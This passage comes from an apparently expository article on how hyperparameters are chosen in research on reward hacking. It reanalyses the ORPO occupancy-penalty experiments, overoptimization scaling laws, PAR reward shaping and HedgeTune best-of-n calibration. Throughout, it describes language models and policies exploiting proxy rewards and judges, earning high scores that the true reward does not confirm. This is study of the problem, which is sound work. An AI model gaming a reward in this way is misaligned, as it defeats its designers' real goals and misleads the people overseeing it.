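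| Baseline only | Baseline | Some searched setting of the baseline beats the new method. A designer may not be able to find it. |
| New method only | New method | Some searched setting of the new method beats the baseline. A designer may not be able to find it. |
| New method only | Baseline | The baseline beats the new method under every rule that picks from the searched settings. |

A result is informative when the side with access to the true reward loses. If the new method loses instead, the result is informative only if the method scores below every setting of the baseline, because it would then lose under any selection rule. Readers can check this only if the paper reports the true return at each setting.

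### Neglected baselines

Reviewers in machine learning have mostly worried about the opposite fault, where a carefully tuned new method beats a carelessly tuned baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a weak baseline can make a mediocre method look strong.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) documented a well-known case of a neglected baseline in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. Several new network designs had appeared to predict text better than the LSTM, a long-established design. They tuned old and new designs with the same automatic search, and the standard LSTM outperformed the newer models. It also set new records on two common test collections. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, made a similar comparison of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network.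 With enough tuning and restarts, most versions reached similar scores, and none of those tested consistently beat an early version of the method.

Recent audits have also found poorly tuned baselines. Wen and colleagues examined claims that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Several of the papers making these claims had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, which matches the speedup claimed for many of the new optimizers. Some of the improvement remained against a well-tuned AdamW, but none of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

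In the LoRA literature, little or none of the variants' reported advantage over plain LoRA seems to remain once plain LoRA is tuned too. Of the 64 papers that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 46 gave results at a single fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank (the size of the added matrices) together. They then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants themselves. On mathematics problems with a small Qwen model, the best accuracies of all ten methods lay within 0.84 percentage points, and the winner led by 0.02, far too little to be meaningful with three runs per setting. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how a fixed learning rate can produce a winner. On a group of classification tasks, plain LoRA's average score rises from 54.22 at a very low learning rate to 90.75 at a higher one. Some variants have an advantage at low rates, but it fades as plain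 LoRA approaches its peak.

The remedy in these fields is to tune the baseline properly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) recommends finding settings that at least match the baseline's originally reported performance. When the true reward is hidden, researchers who follow this advice can use oracle selection without noticing. If the original paper chose its penalty by true return, matching its score means choosing the penalty by true return again.

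### What a method can reach and what it delivers

The dispute over oracle selection is partly about two different quantities. One is the maximum of V(h), the true return a method can reach with its best setting. The other is V(h₀), the true return it delivers with the setting a designer would pick without seeing the true reward.

Researchers have good reasons to measure the maximum. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* accepts this for a newly introduced algorithm, since one that does badly even after extensive tuning probably has a deeper problem. It considers such tuning appropriate if there is reason to think someone could later develop a way to set the new hyperparameters automatically.

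*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives an example from reward hacking. The researchers trained a language model on scores from a second model, the judge, and it learned to earn high scores that a stronger judge did not confirm. They then penalised departures from the original model at four weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, and the stronger judge found similar hacking at every weight. If even the best of these weights fails, no rule for choosing among them could have made the penalty work, so the researchers did not need to decide which rule a designer would use. The result applies only to the weights they tried, since a large enough weight would keep the model as it was. A dense search is needed to show that no setting works, though one good setting is enough to show that a method can work.

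Oracle selection also helps researchers study selection rules. *The Challenges of Hyperparameter Tuning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) uses it in estimating how much a treatment changes an outcome. This field has a similar difficulty because the validation data lack the true effects, though the test data can contain them. The oracle picks the model with the lowest test error, and the gap in error between that model and the one a practical rule picks is the most that a better rule could gain.

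*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* generally advises against reporting the performance of a method's best setting, though it allows exceptions. The objection is that readers take this maximum for what the method delivers. The guide treats real use as a separate problem. An operator who wants a learning algorithm to control a data centre's cooling may be unable to test even a handful of settings on the real system, and needs one with its settings already chosen.

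That advice matters more where reward hacking is possible. In most of machine learning, a badly chosen setting lowers performance, and the user can see that the results are poor. Here it may produce a policy that does more harm than the reference policy while earning an excellent proxy reward. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found similarly misleading results even without a misspecified reward. The researchers compared the values that learning algorithms estimated for their policies from recorded data with the returns those policies actually earned, and found that the estimates were too high on every task. In the extreme cases, which included tasks with simulated humanoid bodies, the estimates made the policy from an algorithm called D4PG look like the best when it was the worst.

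The maximum is therefore a useful guide to real performance only if a designer can find a good setting without the true reward. That is easier when most settings are good, so a method with a lower maximum may be better to use. If one method earns 50, 52 and 51 at its three settings and another earns 70, 20 and 5, oracle selection ranks the second higher by 18 points. But a designer who picks a setting at random would average 51 with the first method and about 32 with the second. If the reference policy earns 40, two of the second method's three settings are worse than keeping that policy.

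## When every method is tuned on the true reward: the occupancy-regularisation experiments

An experimenter can also use oracle selection for every method, including their own. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in the four simulated testbeds and the language-model testbed described at the start. They compared six penalties for keeping a policy close to its reference policy, trained policies at many coefficients for each penalty, and reported the coefficient with the highest median true reward. Their appendix gives the true reward at all the other coefficients, so readers can apply a different selection rule and check whether the same penalties still perform best.

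### From a correlation to a coefficient

The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues favour follows from their definition of a proxy. The occupancy measure of a policy, written μ, is the share of its time that the policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

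$$r = \mathrm{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R}(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} \cdot \frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right]$$

Each σ is the standard deviation of a reward over the reference policy's behaviour. In the traffic testbed, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as cars drive as people do. The definition places no condition on states that the reference policy never visits, such as a car permanently parked on the ramp.

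Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much true reward any policy π gains over the reference policy:

$$\frac{J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are. For each state-action pair, it squares the difference between the two policies' shares of time and divides by the reference policy's share, then adds up the results. It is infinite if π visits a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits, so the theorem excludes such policies.

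The proof splits the proxy, in standardised units, into r times the true reward and a remainder. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy, and a change of policy can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond this amount must come from the true reward. If r is 0.6 and χ² is 1, for example, the remainder can add at most 0.8. A policy that gains 0.9 standard deviations of proxy reward must then have gained at least 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, standard deviations of true reward. If it gains only 0.7, the bound is negative and does not guarantee any gain in true reward.

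Maximising the right-hand side is the same as maximising

$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde{R}} \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

The theory therefore supplies a value for the coefficient, which most penalties lack. If σ is the proxy's standard deviation and r is its correlation with the true reward, the coefficient is 0.87σ for r = 0.5, 0.44σ for r = 0.9 and 0.20σ for r = 0.98. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) said that designers who have the reference policy can optimise the right-hand side without the true reward. That is right for the proxy gain and the divergence, but nobody can compute r from the proxy alone.

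A designer can still find the upper limit of the useful range of coefficients without consulting the true reward. The argument in the proof also shows that no policy's proxy gain can exceed σ√χ². At a coefficient of σ, then, no policy can score higher on the penalised objective than the reference policy does, so a larger coefficient would serve no purpose. This limit depends only on the proxy and the reference policy. Choosing a coefficient below it requires r, but r need only be measured on ordinary behaviour. Experts could score a sample of human driving, for instance, without seeing any policy trained on the proxy. If the proxy is itself a learned model, its error on such a sample gives a lower bound on r, because Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a mean squared error of at most ε times the true reward's variance implies r ≥ 1 − ε.

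The theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on their definition, objects that their method trains against one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee for the wider class of proxies with the same correlation.

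### Penalising actions or the states they lead to

The usual penalty in language-model training compares the action distributions of the new policy and the reference policy in each state the new policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this type can guarantee an improvement in true reward, because small changes in action can add up to large changes in which states the policy visits.

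In their counterexample, the agent starts in a state that the true reward favours, and can leave for a state that the proxy favours, from which it never returns. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy leaves with a probability of 1% at each step, and spends half of its (discounted) time in each state. A new policy leaves with a probability of 2%. The actions have hardly changed, so the penalty for changing them is small, but the agent now spends two-thirds of its time in the state that the proxy favours. Similarly, in the glucose testbed, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step can let the patient's glucose drift far out of the healthy range, and an occupancy penalty responds directly to that drift.

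The second choice is the measure of distance. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. If a policy visits a state 1,000 times as often as the reference does, each visit adds about 7 to the KL divergence and about 1,000 to chi-squared.

Action penalties are easy to compute, but computing a policy's occupancy measure in a large simulator is infeasible. Laidlaw and colleagues instead estimate the ratio of the new policy's occupancy measure to the reference policy's, using a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' states and actions. They use its output to compute a penalty, subtract the penalty from the proxy reward, update the policy with PPO, a standard algorithm, and repeat. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized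 Policy Optimization (ORPO).

### The experiment and its main table

Each of the six penalties pairs one of the two distance measures with one of three descriptions of behaviour: actions, states, or states and actions together. The state-only version has the same guarantee if the rewards depend only on the state. In the language-model testbed, each answer counts as a single action, so action and occupancy penalties are identical and only two penalties remain to compare.

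For the chi-squared penalties in the simulators, Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven coefficients, from σ/100 to σ. They had no theory to set the range for KL, so they tried 13 or 14 coefficients over a much wider range. With five seeds per setting, the sweep comes to more than 1,300 training runs. The table gives the reported median true reward at the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomato garden |
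|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | same as actions | 9.07 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | same as actions | 7.07 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
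| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that occupancy penalties consistently beat action penalties outside the language-model testbed. Penalties on states and actions together do so in all eight comparisons where both methods use the same measure of distance. State-only penalties lose to action penalties in the traffic testbed, by a wide margin with chi-squared and a negligible one with KL. Chi-squared beats KL less consistently, winning 8 of the 13 direct comparisons, and KL gives the best result in the pandemic testbed.

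The glucose results are the most convincing. None of the 21 coefficients for action penalties produced a median above the reference policy's −72.6, although the experimenters could pick the best of them by true reward. The action penalties did worse than the occupancy penalties despite benefiting more from luck. Their true rewards varied between seeds by around 10 thousand, against 0.6 thousand for the best occupancy penalty, so the highest of the 21 medians is probably several thousand too high. However, the chi-squared action penalty did best at the strongest coefficient tried, which suggests that the search stopped too early. A stronger penalty might have matched the reference policy, but it would have had to do far better than that to change the result.

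### Whether the penalties had equal help

Laidlaw and colleagues applied the same selection rule to every penalty, which is fairer than applying it to only some, but the rule still helped the penalties unequally in several ways.

KL had about twice as many coefficients to choose from as chi-squared, but many of the extra ones were so weak that the policies hacked, so they probably added little to KL's best scores. Occupancy penalties came in two versions, so in most of the simulators the best occupancy penalty was chosen from 42 settings and the best action penalty from 21. The occupancy penalties also needed the discriminator, whose design involves further choices. Training it after the policy instead of before lowered the pandemic score from −10.68 to −11.51, and Laidlaw and colleagues recommend training it first because of such true-reward results. Making a limit on the discriminator's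 output ten times larger or smaller changed little in any simulator.

The main table understates how well the two KL occupancy penalties did in the tomato garden. It lists 7.07 and 6.86, which according to the full results are the scores at a coefficient of 0.8. Both penalties did better at 0.08, scoring 7.62 and 7.32. The chi-squared penalties still scored much higher, at 9.07 and 9.17.

Selecting by the median can also hide failed runs. In traffic, the state-only KL penalty won with a coefficient that had one or two very bad runs among its five seeds. If there was only one, at about −58 thousand, the mean was about −12.6 thousand, far below the reference policy. Most designers would surely prefer the next stronger coefficient, which has a slightly lower median, −1.47 thousand, but a standard deviation of only 0.2 thousand.

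The language-model testbed has a similar case. Laidlaw and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare answers from the policies trained with the winning chi-squared and KL coefficients against those from the reference policy. The chi-squared policies won 52 to 54% of comparisons, depending on the seed. The KL policies won a median of 51.5%, but one seed won only 11.9%. This failure barely showed in the scores from the larger reward model, which stood in for the true reward and was used to choose the coefficient. Those scores had a standard deviation of only 0.27 across the five KL runs, so none can have been much below 16, compared with 9.16 for training without a penalty.

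### An upper limit that is not one

Laidlaw and colleagues used the score from training on the true reward as their upper limit. In the traffic and glucose testbeds, the best penalised policy covered about 85% of the distance from the reference policy to this limit, but in the pandemic testbed it covered only about 21%. In the tomato garden, the best penalised policy scored 9.17, higher than the 8.54 from training on the true reward. The standard deviations were about 0.1, so seed noise cannot explain the difference.

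No policy can beat the best possible policy for the true reward, so training on the true reward must have stopped short of it. One possible reason is that a policy trained on the true reward alone has to discover where a competent gardener spends its time. The occupancy penalty draws the new policy towards those places, because the garden's reference policy was itself trained on the true reward, so the penalty works partly as a demonstration. In the garden, Laidlaw and colleagues did not start training from a copy of the reference policy. They also tuned the general training settings mainly so that training on the proxy would succeed and lead to hacking, and those settings may not suit the true reward. The experiments do not separate these explanations. Either way, the score from training on the true reward depends on the settings, as it does for the other methods, and the upper limits in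 the other testbeds may also be too low.

### The same runs under other selection rules

The next table shows results for the three chi-squared penalties under other rules for choosing the coefficient. The largest coefficient the theory allows is σ, and the one it prescribes lies between σ/2 and σ for any correlation up to 0.87. The middle of the seven coefficients is σ/10. The average over all seven is the result a designer could expect from picking one at random. All figures are medians over five seeds or averages of those medians. Some differ from the main table by a few tenths, as they do in the source.

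| Testbed | Penalty on | Best | σ | σ/2 | σ/10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (reference −2.28) | actions | −1.29 | −1.70 | −1.29 | −62.01 | −42.72 |
| | states | −2.18 | −2.46 | −2.18 | −56.53 | −40.87 |
| | states and actions | −1.15 | −1.85 | −1.38 | −1.35 | −25.34 |
| Pandemic (reference −12.26) | actions | −12.29 | −12.39 | −12.29 | −12.45 | −19.62 |
| | states | −10.68 | −10.73 | −10.78 | −10.99 | −11.13 |
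| | states and actions | −11.17 | −12.20 | −12.34 | −12.02 | −14.10 |
| Glucose (reference −72.6) | actions | −74.8 | −74.8 | −85.6 | −76.6 | −156.2 |
| | states | −54.3 | −57.1 | −54.3 | −109.7 | −169.8 |
| | states and actions | −47.5 | −113.3 | −50.9 | −55.2 | −93.0 |
| Tomato garden (reference 5.86) | actions | 6.24 | 6.14 | 6.19 | 6.17 | 5.35 |
| | states | 9.07 | 7.95 | 8.64 | 9.06 | 6.44 |
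| | states and actions | 9.17 | 7.99 | 8.61 | 9.16 | 6.44 |

The penalty on states and actions beats the action penalty in all four simulators, both at the middle coefficient and on average, as it does under oracle selection. At the middle coefficient, it also beats the reference policy in all four. The traffic result is less reliable than it looks, because a standard deviation of 30 thousand suggests that two of the five runs failed.

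The ranking only partly holds at the theory's coefficients. With σ/2, the action penalty does slightly better than the penalty on states and actions in traffic and the pandemic testbed, by margins that could easily be noise, and much worse in the other two. With σ, it does slightly better in traffic and much better in glucose, where the penalty on states and actions gives −113.3 thousand and so counts as hacking.

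The glucose result is odd, because a coefficient of σ should be the safest on the list. If a policy earns less true reward than the reference policy, the theorem implies that its penalised objective is below zero, while the reference scores zero. Training started from a copy of the reference, so if the theorem's conditions hold, training made the penalised objective worse. The fault probably lies in the estimated divergence or the training algorithm, not in the theorem. The garden result is better than the theory predicts. At σ, the penalised policy should do no better on its objective than the reference, yet its true reward is 7.99, against 5.86 for the reference. ORPO as implemented therefore follows the formula that motivates it only loosely, and a designer who computed r exactly would still not know whether the resulting coefficient was good.

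Tuning on the true reward usually selected a weaker penalty than the theory suggests. For states and actions together, it selected σ/5 in traffic, glucose and the garden, which the formula would recommend only for a correlation of 0.98. It selected σ/50 in the pandemic testbed, but σ/5 gives −12.18 there, slightly better than the reference. A designer who had seen any three of the testbeds and copied σ/5 to the fourth would have avoided hacking. The designer would still have used the true reward to choose the coefficient, but on earlier tasks. Four testbeds are too few to show that σ/5 works in general, particularly as Laidlaw and colleagues developed the method on the same four.

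Selecting coefficients by proxy reward tends to pick the weakest one, and all three penalties would have done badly with it. At σ/100, all twelve medians are below the reference policy's. In the garden, the two occupancy penalties score 0.64 and 0.53 at that coefficient, worse than the 2.35 from training with no penalty.

### What robustness to the coefficient adds

Laidlaw and colleagues also claim that chi-squared and occupancy penalties seem to work over a wider range of coefficients. This matters more for real use than the best scores do.

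The chi-squared sweeps support the occupancy part of the claim well. Across the four simulators, the penalty on states and actions beats the reference policy at 17 of 28 coefficients, compared with 14 for the state-only penalty and 7 for the action penalty. A stricter test compares the penalty on states and actions, at each of its seven coefficients per simulator, with the best action penalty of either kind, chosen by the oracle. The occupancy penalty wins at five coefficients in the garden, four in the pandemic testbed and three in glucose, but only one in traffic, so its traffic win depends much more on oracle selection than the others do.

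The evidence for chi-squared over KL is strongest in the language-model testbed, where both were tried at the same nine coefficients. Chi-squared beats the reference policy at five of them, from 0.0008 to 0.08, and KL at two, 0.025 and 0.08. At the middle coefficient, chi-squared scores 16.71 and KL 12.73, although their best scores differ by 0.13. The two penalties are not equally strong at the same coefficient, so a higher range would have made KL look better at the middle. But moving the range would have little effect on how widely each penalty works, and chi-squared's good coefficients span a factor of 100 while KL's span a factor of about 3. In glucose, by contrast, the penalties on states and actions beat the reference over a fivefold range of coefficients with either measure.

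Even when a wide range of coefficients works well, results can worsen sharply just outside it. For the penalty on states and actions in traffic, halving the coefficient from σ/10 to σ/20 lowers the median from −1.35 thousand to −54.35 thousand. In the garden, reducing the coefficient from σ/20 to σ/50 lowers the median from 9.04 to 0.60. The standard deviation at σ/20 is already 4.71, so some runs had probably failed there.

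## Language-model training: stopping points, penalties and calibration set with a gold reward

In the language-model testbed of Laidlaw and colleagues, the regularisation coefficient limited how far a policy could move from its reference. The length of training also limits this, as does the number of answers a model writes for a reward model to choose from. A researcher with a gold reward can use it to set any of the three.

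Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) devised the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

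They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning on the proxy's scores. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the answer with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell as optimisation against the proxy continued. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and G the gold score gained over that policy. The curves that fitted best were

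$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy model and the amount of data behind it. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores.

The gold score does not always fall when the proxy is imperfect. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, though more slowly. The last checkpoint would then be the best, so no one would need to choose a stopping point.

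### The stopping point as a setting

The peak, where the derivative is zero, is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. A researcher needs gold scores to estimate α and β, and therefore to locate the peak. The table shows how much of the peak gain remains at other distances, calculated from the two formulas.

| Distance d, as a multiple of the distance at the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
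|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | −300% | −30% |

Stopping too early does much less harm than stopping too late. For reinforcement learning, the first column can also be read as training time, because without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that stops at half the ideal time keeps most of its gain, but one that continues for three times the ideal time ends up worse than the starting policy.

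Reporting each run at its gold peak is therefore oracle selection, with the checkpoints as candidates. Reporting every run at a step fixed in advance avoids this but favours slow methods. Suppose two methods follow the same curve, one at half the speed of the other. At the step where the slow method peaks, the fast one has fallen to 61% of its peak. The slow method looks far better, although the fast one reached the same peak in half as many steps. An experimenter who has seen the curves can also choose the step that favours their own method.

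Stopping every method at the same KL divergence does not make the comparison fair. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same result, and Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the two by KL divergence. The methods look more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning then peaks at a higher gold score.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had nearly the same effect as stopping early. When they varied the penalty's coefficient, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other settings. If it holds, choosing a coefficient by gold score, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, amounts to choosing a stopping point by gold score.

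A designer would not need the gold reward for this decision if they could calculate the right distance beforehand. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose to do so from the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy, which a designer knows. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

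$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Increasing K beyond log(1 + 2pM) does not raise this ceiling. Aouad and colleagues tested the idea with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They report that a law of this form fits with an R² of 97 to 99%.

The formula is hard for a designer to apply because nobody can observe p directly. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3 if p is 1 and 6.4 if p is 0.001. In best-of-n sampling, these limits allow about 1.6 million and 1,600 answers per prompt, respectively. The formula is more useful for adjusting a budget as the data grow than for setting the initial budget.

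### Nine methods under two stopping rules

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the same training runs under both stopping rules in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 examples. As a stand-in for the true reward, they used a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether the trained policy's answers were better than the reference policy's.

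Their own method, Preference As Reward (PAR), changes the reward that the policy receives. If r is the proxy score of an answer and r_ref the proxy score of the reference policy's answer to the same prompt, PAR pays

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Very high proxy scores thus earn almost nothing extra. (By default PAR averages this over ten reference answers, but one turned out to be enough.)

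The first comparison uses the checkpoint after one epoch (one pass through the training prompts). The second uses whichever of each run's ten checkpoints had the highest win rate on a test set, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The table gives win rates against the reference policy, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate set of prompts.

| Method | What it changes | After one epoch (%) | Best checkpoint (%) |
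|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | nothing | 0.10 | 70.48 |
| WARM | averages the weights of five reward models | 60.67 | 70.03 |
| ODIN | separates length from quality in the reward model | 0.00 | 68.96 |
| Reg | discourages large scores when training the reward model | 0.00 | 69.44 |
| Meanstd | rescales scores by their running mean and spread | 0.03 | 69.88 |
| Clip | cuts off extreme scores | 0.00 | 70.55 |
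| Minmax | rescales scores by their running minimum and maximum | 66.98 | 68.95 |
| LSC | applies the logarithm of a sigmoid curve | 47.56 | 72.24 |
| PAR | applies a sigmoid curve | 70.81 | 69.43 |

After one epoch, PAR has the highest win rate, and the win rates of five other methods have fallen to almost zero. When each method is judged at its best checkpoint, all nine win rates are within 3.3 points of each other, and PAR ranks seventh, a point behind plain PPO. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does not improve peak performance, but they argue that it is valuable because it gives designers a longer period in which they can safely stop training. In runs of two epochs, PAR kept its high win rate, while WARM and Minmax did not.

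The best-checkpoint scores contain little selection noise, because Fu and colleagues chose the checkpoints on one set of prompts and graded them on another. PAR's chosen checkpoint scored 1.4 points lower than its last one. That gap is smaller than the standard error, which is about 2.9 points for a win rate near 70% if the test set had 256 prompts, as their appendix indicates. Oracle selection of the checkpoint still adds about 70 points to plain PPO's score, since a designer who lacked the judge and trained for one epoch would have got 0.10%, but it adds nothing to PAR's.

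That makes the one-epoch results seem closer to real use, but they depend on how well each baseline was set up. Fu and colleagues say they tuned the hyperparameters so that the proxy reward would grow continuously, and they describe no separate search for each baseline. Their criterion needs no true reward, but it tends to favour settings that let a policy hack the proxy. They list a single KL coefficient, 0.005. In another of their experiments, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 increased PPO's win rate, so the plain baseline apparently ran with a penalty 20 times weaker than one that had helped.

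The same coefficient also penalizes each method differently. PAR shrinks the reward, which makes a fixed penalty stronger relative to it. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so a small rise in r raises PAR's reward by at most a quarter as much. Near the start of training, a coefficient of 0.005 in PAR therefore acts like one of 0.02 on the raw proxy score. Once an answer scores 3 points above the reference answer, the slope has dropped to 0.045, and the same coefficient acts like 0.11.

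Some of PAR's advantage may thus come from a KL penalty that tightens as the proxy score rises. Comparing PAR with plain PPO at a coefficient of 0.1 would be a natural way to check this, but the benchmark tables do not include that baseline. PAR's lead on AlpacaEval 2.0 is also smaller than the abstract's figure of at least 5 percentage points. In the table, PAR is 3.8 points ahead of Minmax, or 4.4 without the adjustment for length.

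The training algorithm mattered at least as much as the reward. With GRPO, which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking in their setting, and PAR did only slightly better than the unmodified reward late in training.

### HedgeTune and the best number of samples

In all these experiments, the method itself never uses the gold reward, though the experimenter's choices may depend on it. HedgeTune, the algorithm in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025), instead takes the gold reward as an explicit input. It uses a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores to set how strongly to select on the proxy.

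For best-of-n sampling, this means choosing n. Rank the possible answers to a prompt by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n answers lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. If g(u) is the average gold reward of answers at position u, the expected gold reward of best-of-n is

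$$G(n) = \int_0^1 g(u)\, n\, u^{n-1}\, du$$

At the best n the derivative is zero, which gives the condition that HedgeTune solves:

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0$$

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative for positions below exp(−1/n) and positive for positions above it. Raising n therefore moves probability from answers below that position to answers above it, and at the best n this shift no longer increases the gold reward. Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, G rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once, so standard numerical methods can find the turning point.

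As an invented example, take g(u) = u − u⁸¹. The gold reward rises almost in step with the proxy until about the 95th percentile and then drops to zero at the very top, where the answers exploit the proxy's mistakes. The integral becomes

$$G(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+81}$$

and the condition reduces to 81(n + 1)² = (n + 81)², so the best n is 9.

| Answers sampled (n) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
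|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gold reward | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

A designer who chose n = 100 on the assumption that more samples are better would get a worse result than by returning a single random answer, and this would count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But any n from 4 to 20 keeps at least 94% of the best score, so a rough calibration with few gold scores would be enough in a case like this.

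HedgeTune also calibrates soft best-of-n, which samples n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). At λ = 0 all n answers are equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. At the best λ, the selected answers' positions in the proxy ranking have zero covariance with their gold rewards. Below that value, higher-ranked answers still tend to have higher gold rewards, so increasing λ helps.

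Khalaf and colleagues call the need for gold scores a main limitation. They suggest obtaining the scores once, from a language-model judge or a reward model that is too expensive for routine use. This calibrates one proxy against a better one. It is probably safer than training on the better proxy, because choosing a single number gives little opportunity to exploit that proxy's mistakes.

A controlled experiment used 60,000 answers to one prompt, with the proxy made misleading for those with the highest scores. With the top 5% affected, calibrated soft best-of-n earned about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. A second experiment used real trained proxy models with 44 million parameters to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When hacking appeared, calibrated soft best-of-n reached the peak gold reward and avoided the later decline.

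The 10% gain does not show that soft selection is better than ordinary best-of-n, because only soft selection used the gold scores. Those scores can also calibrate n, and HedgeTune calibrates both n and λ, so the fair comparison is between soft best-of-n at its best λ and ordinary best-of-n at its best n. For the trained proxies, Khalaf and colleagues describe the soft version as attaining the peak, not exceeding it, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the calibration.

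### SLOP and equal access to the gold reward

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend HedgeTune from one setting to several. They combine language models and reward models into a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", or SLOP, which gives answer y to prompt x a probability proportional to

$$p_1(y \mid x)^{\omega_1}\, p_2(y \mid x)^{\omega_2} \cdots p_m(y \mid x)^{\omega_m}$$

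Each p is the probability that one model assigns to the answer, and for a reward model it is proportional to the exponential of the reward. The weights ω may be negative, so the pool can give less probability to answers that a consistently wrong model rates highly. Wang and colleagues set the weights by gradient ascent on the average gold reward over 200 calibration questions.

In the main test, four small language models jointly chose answers to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. One model wrote up to 200 answers per question, so calibration can involve 40,000 gold evaluations. These take little effort in mathematics, because a program can compare every answer with the known solution and a designer needs only 200 solutions. Most designers could not afford to have people judge each answer.

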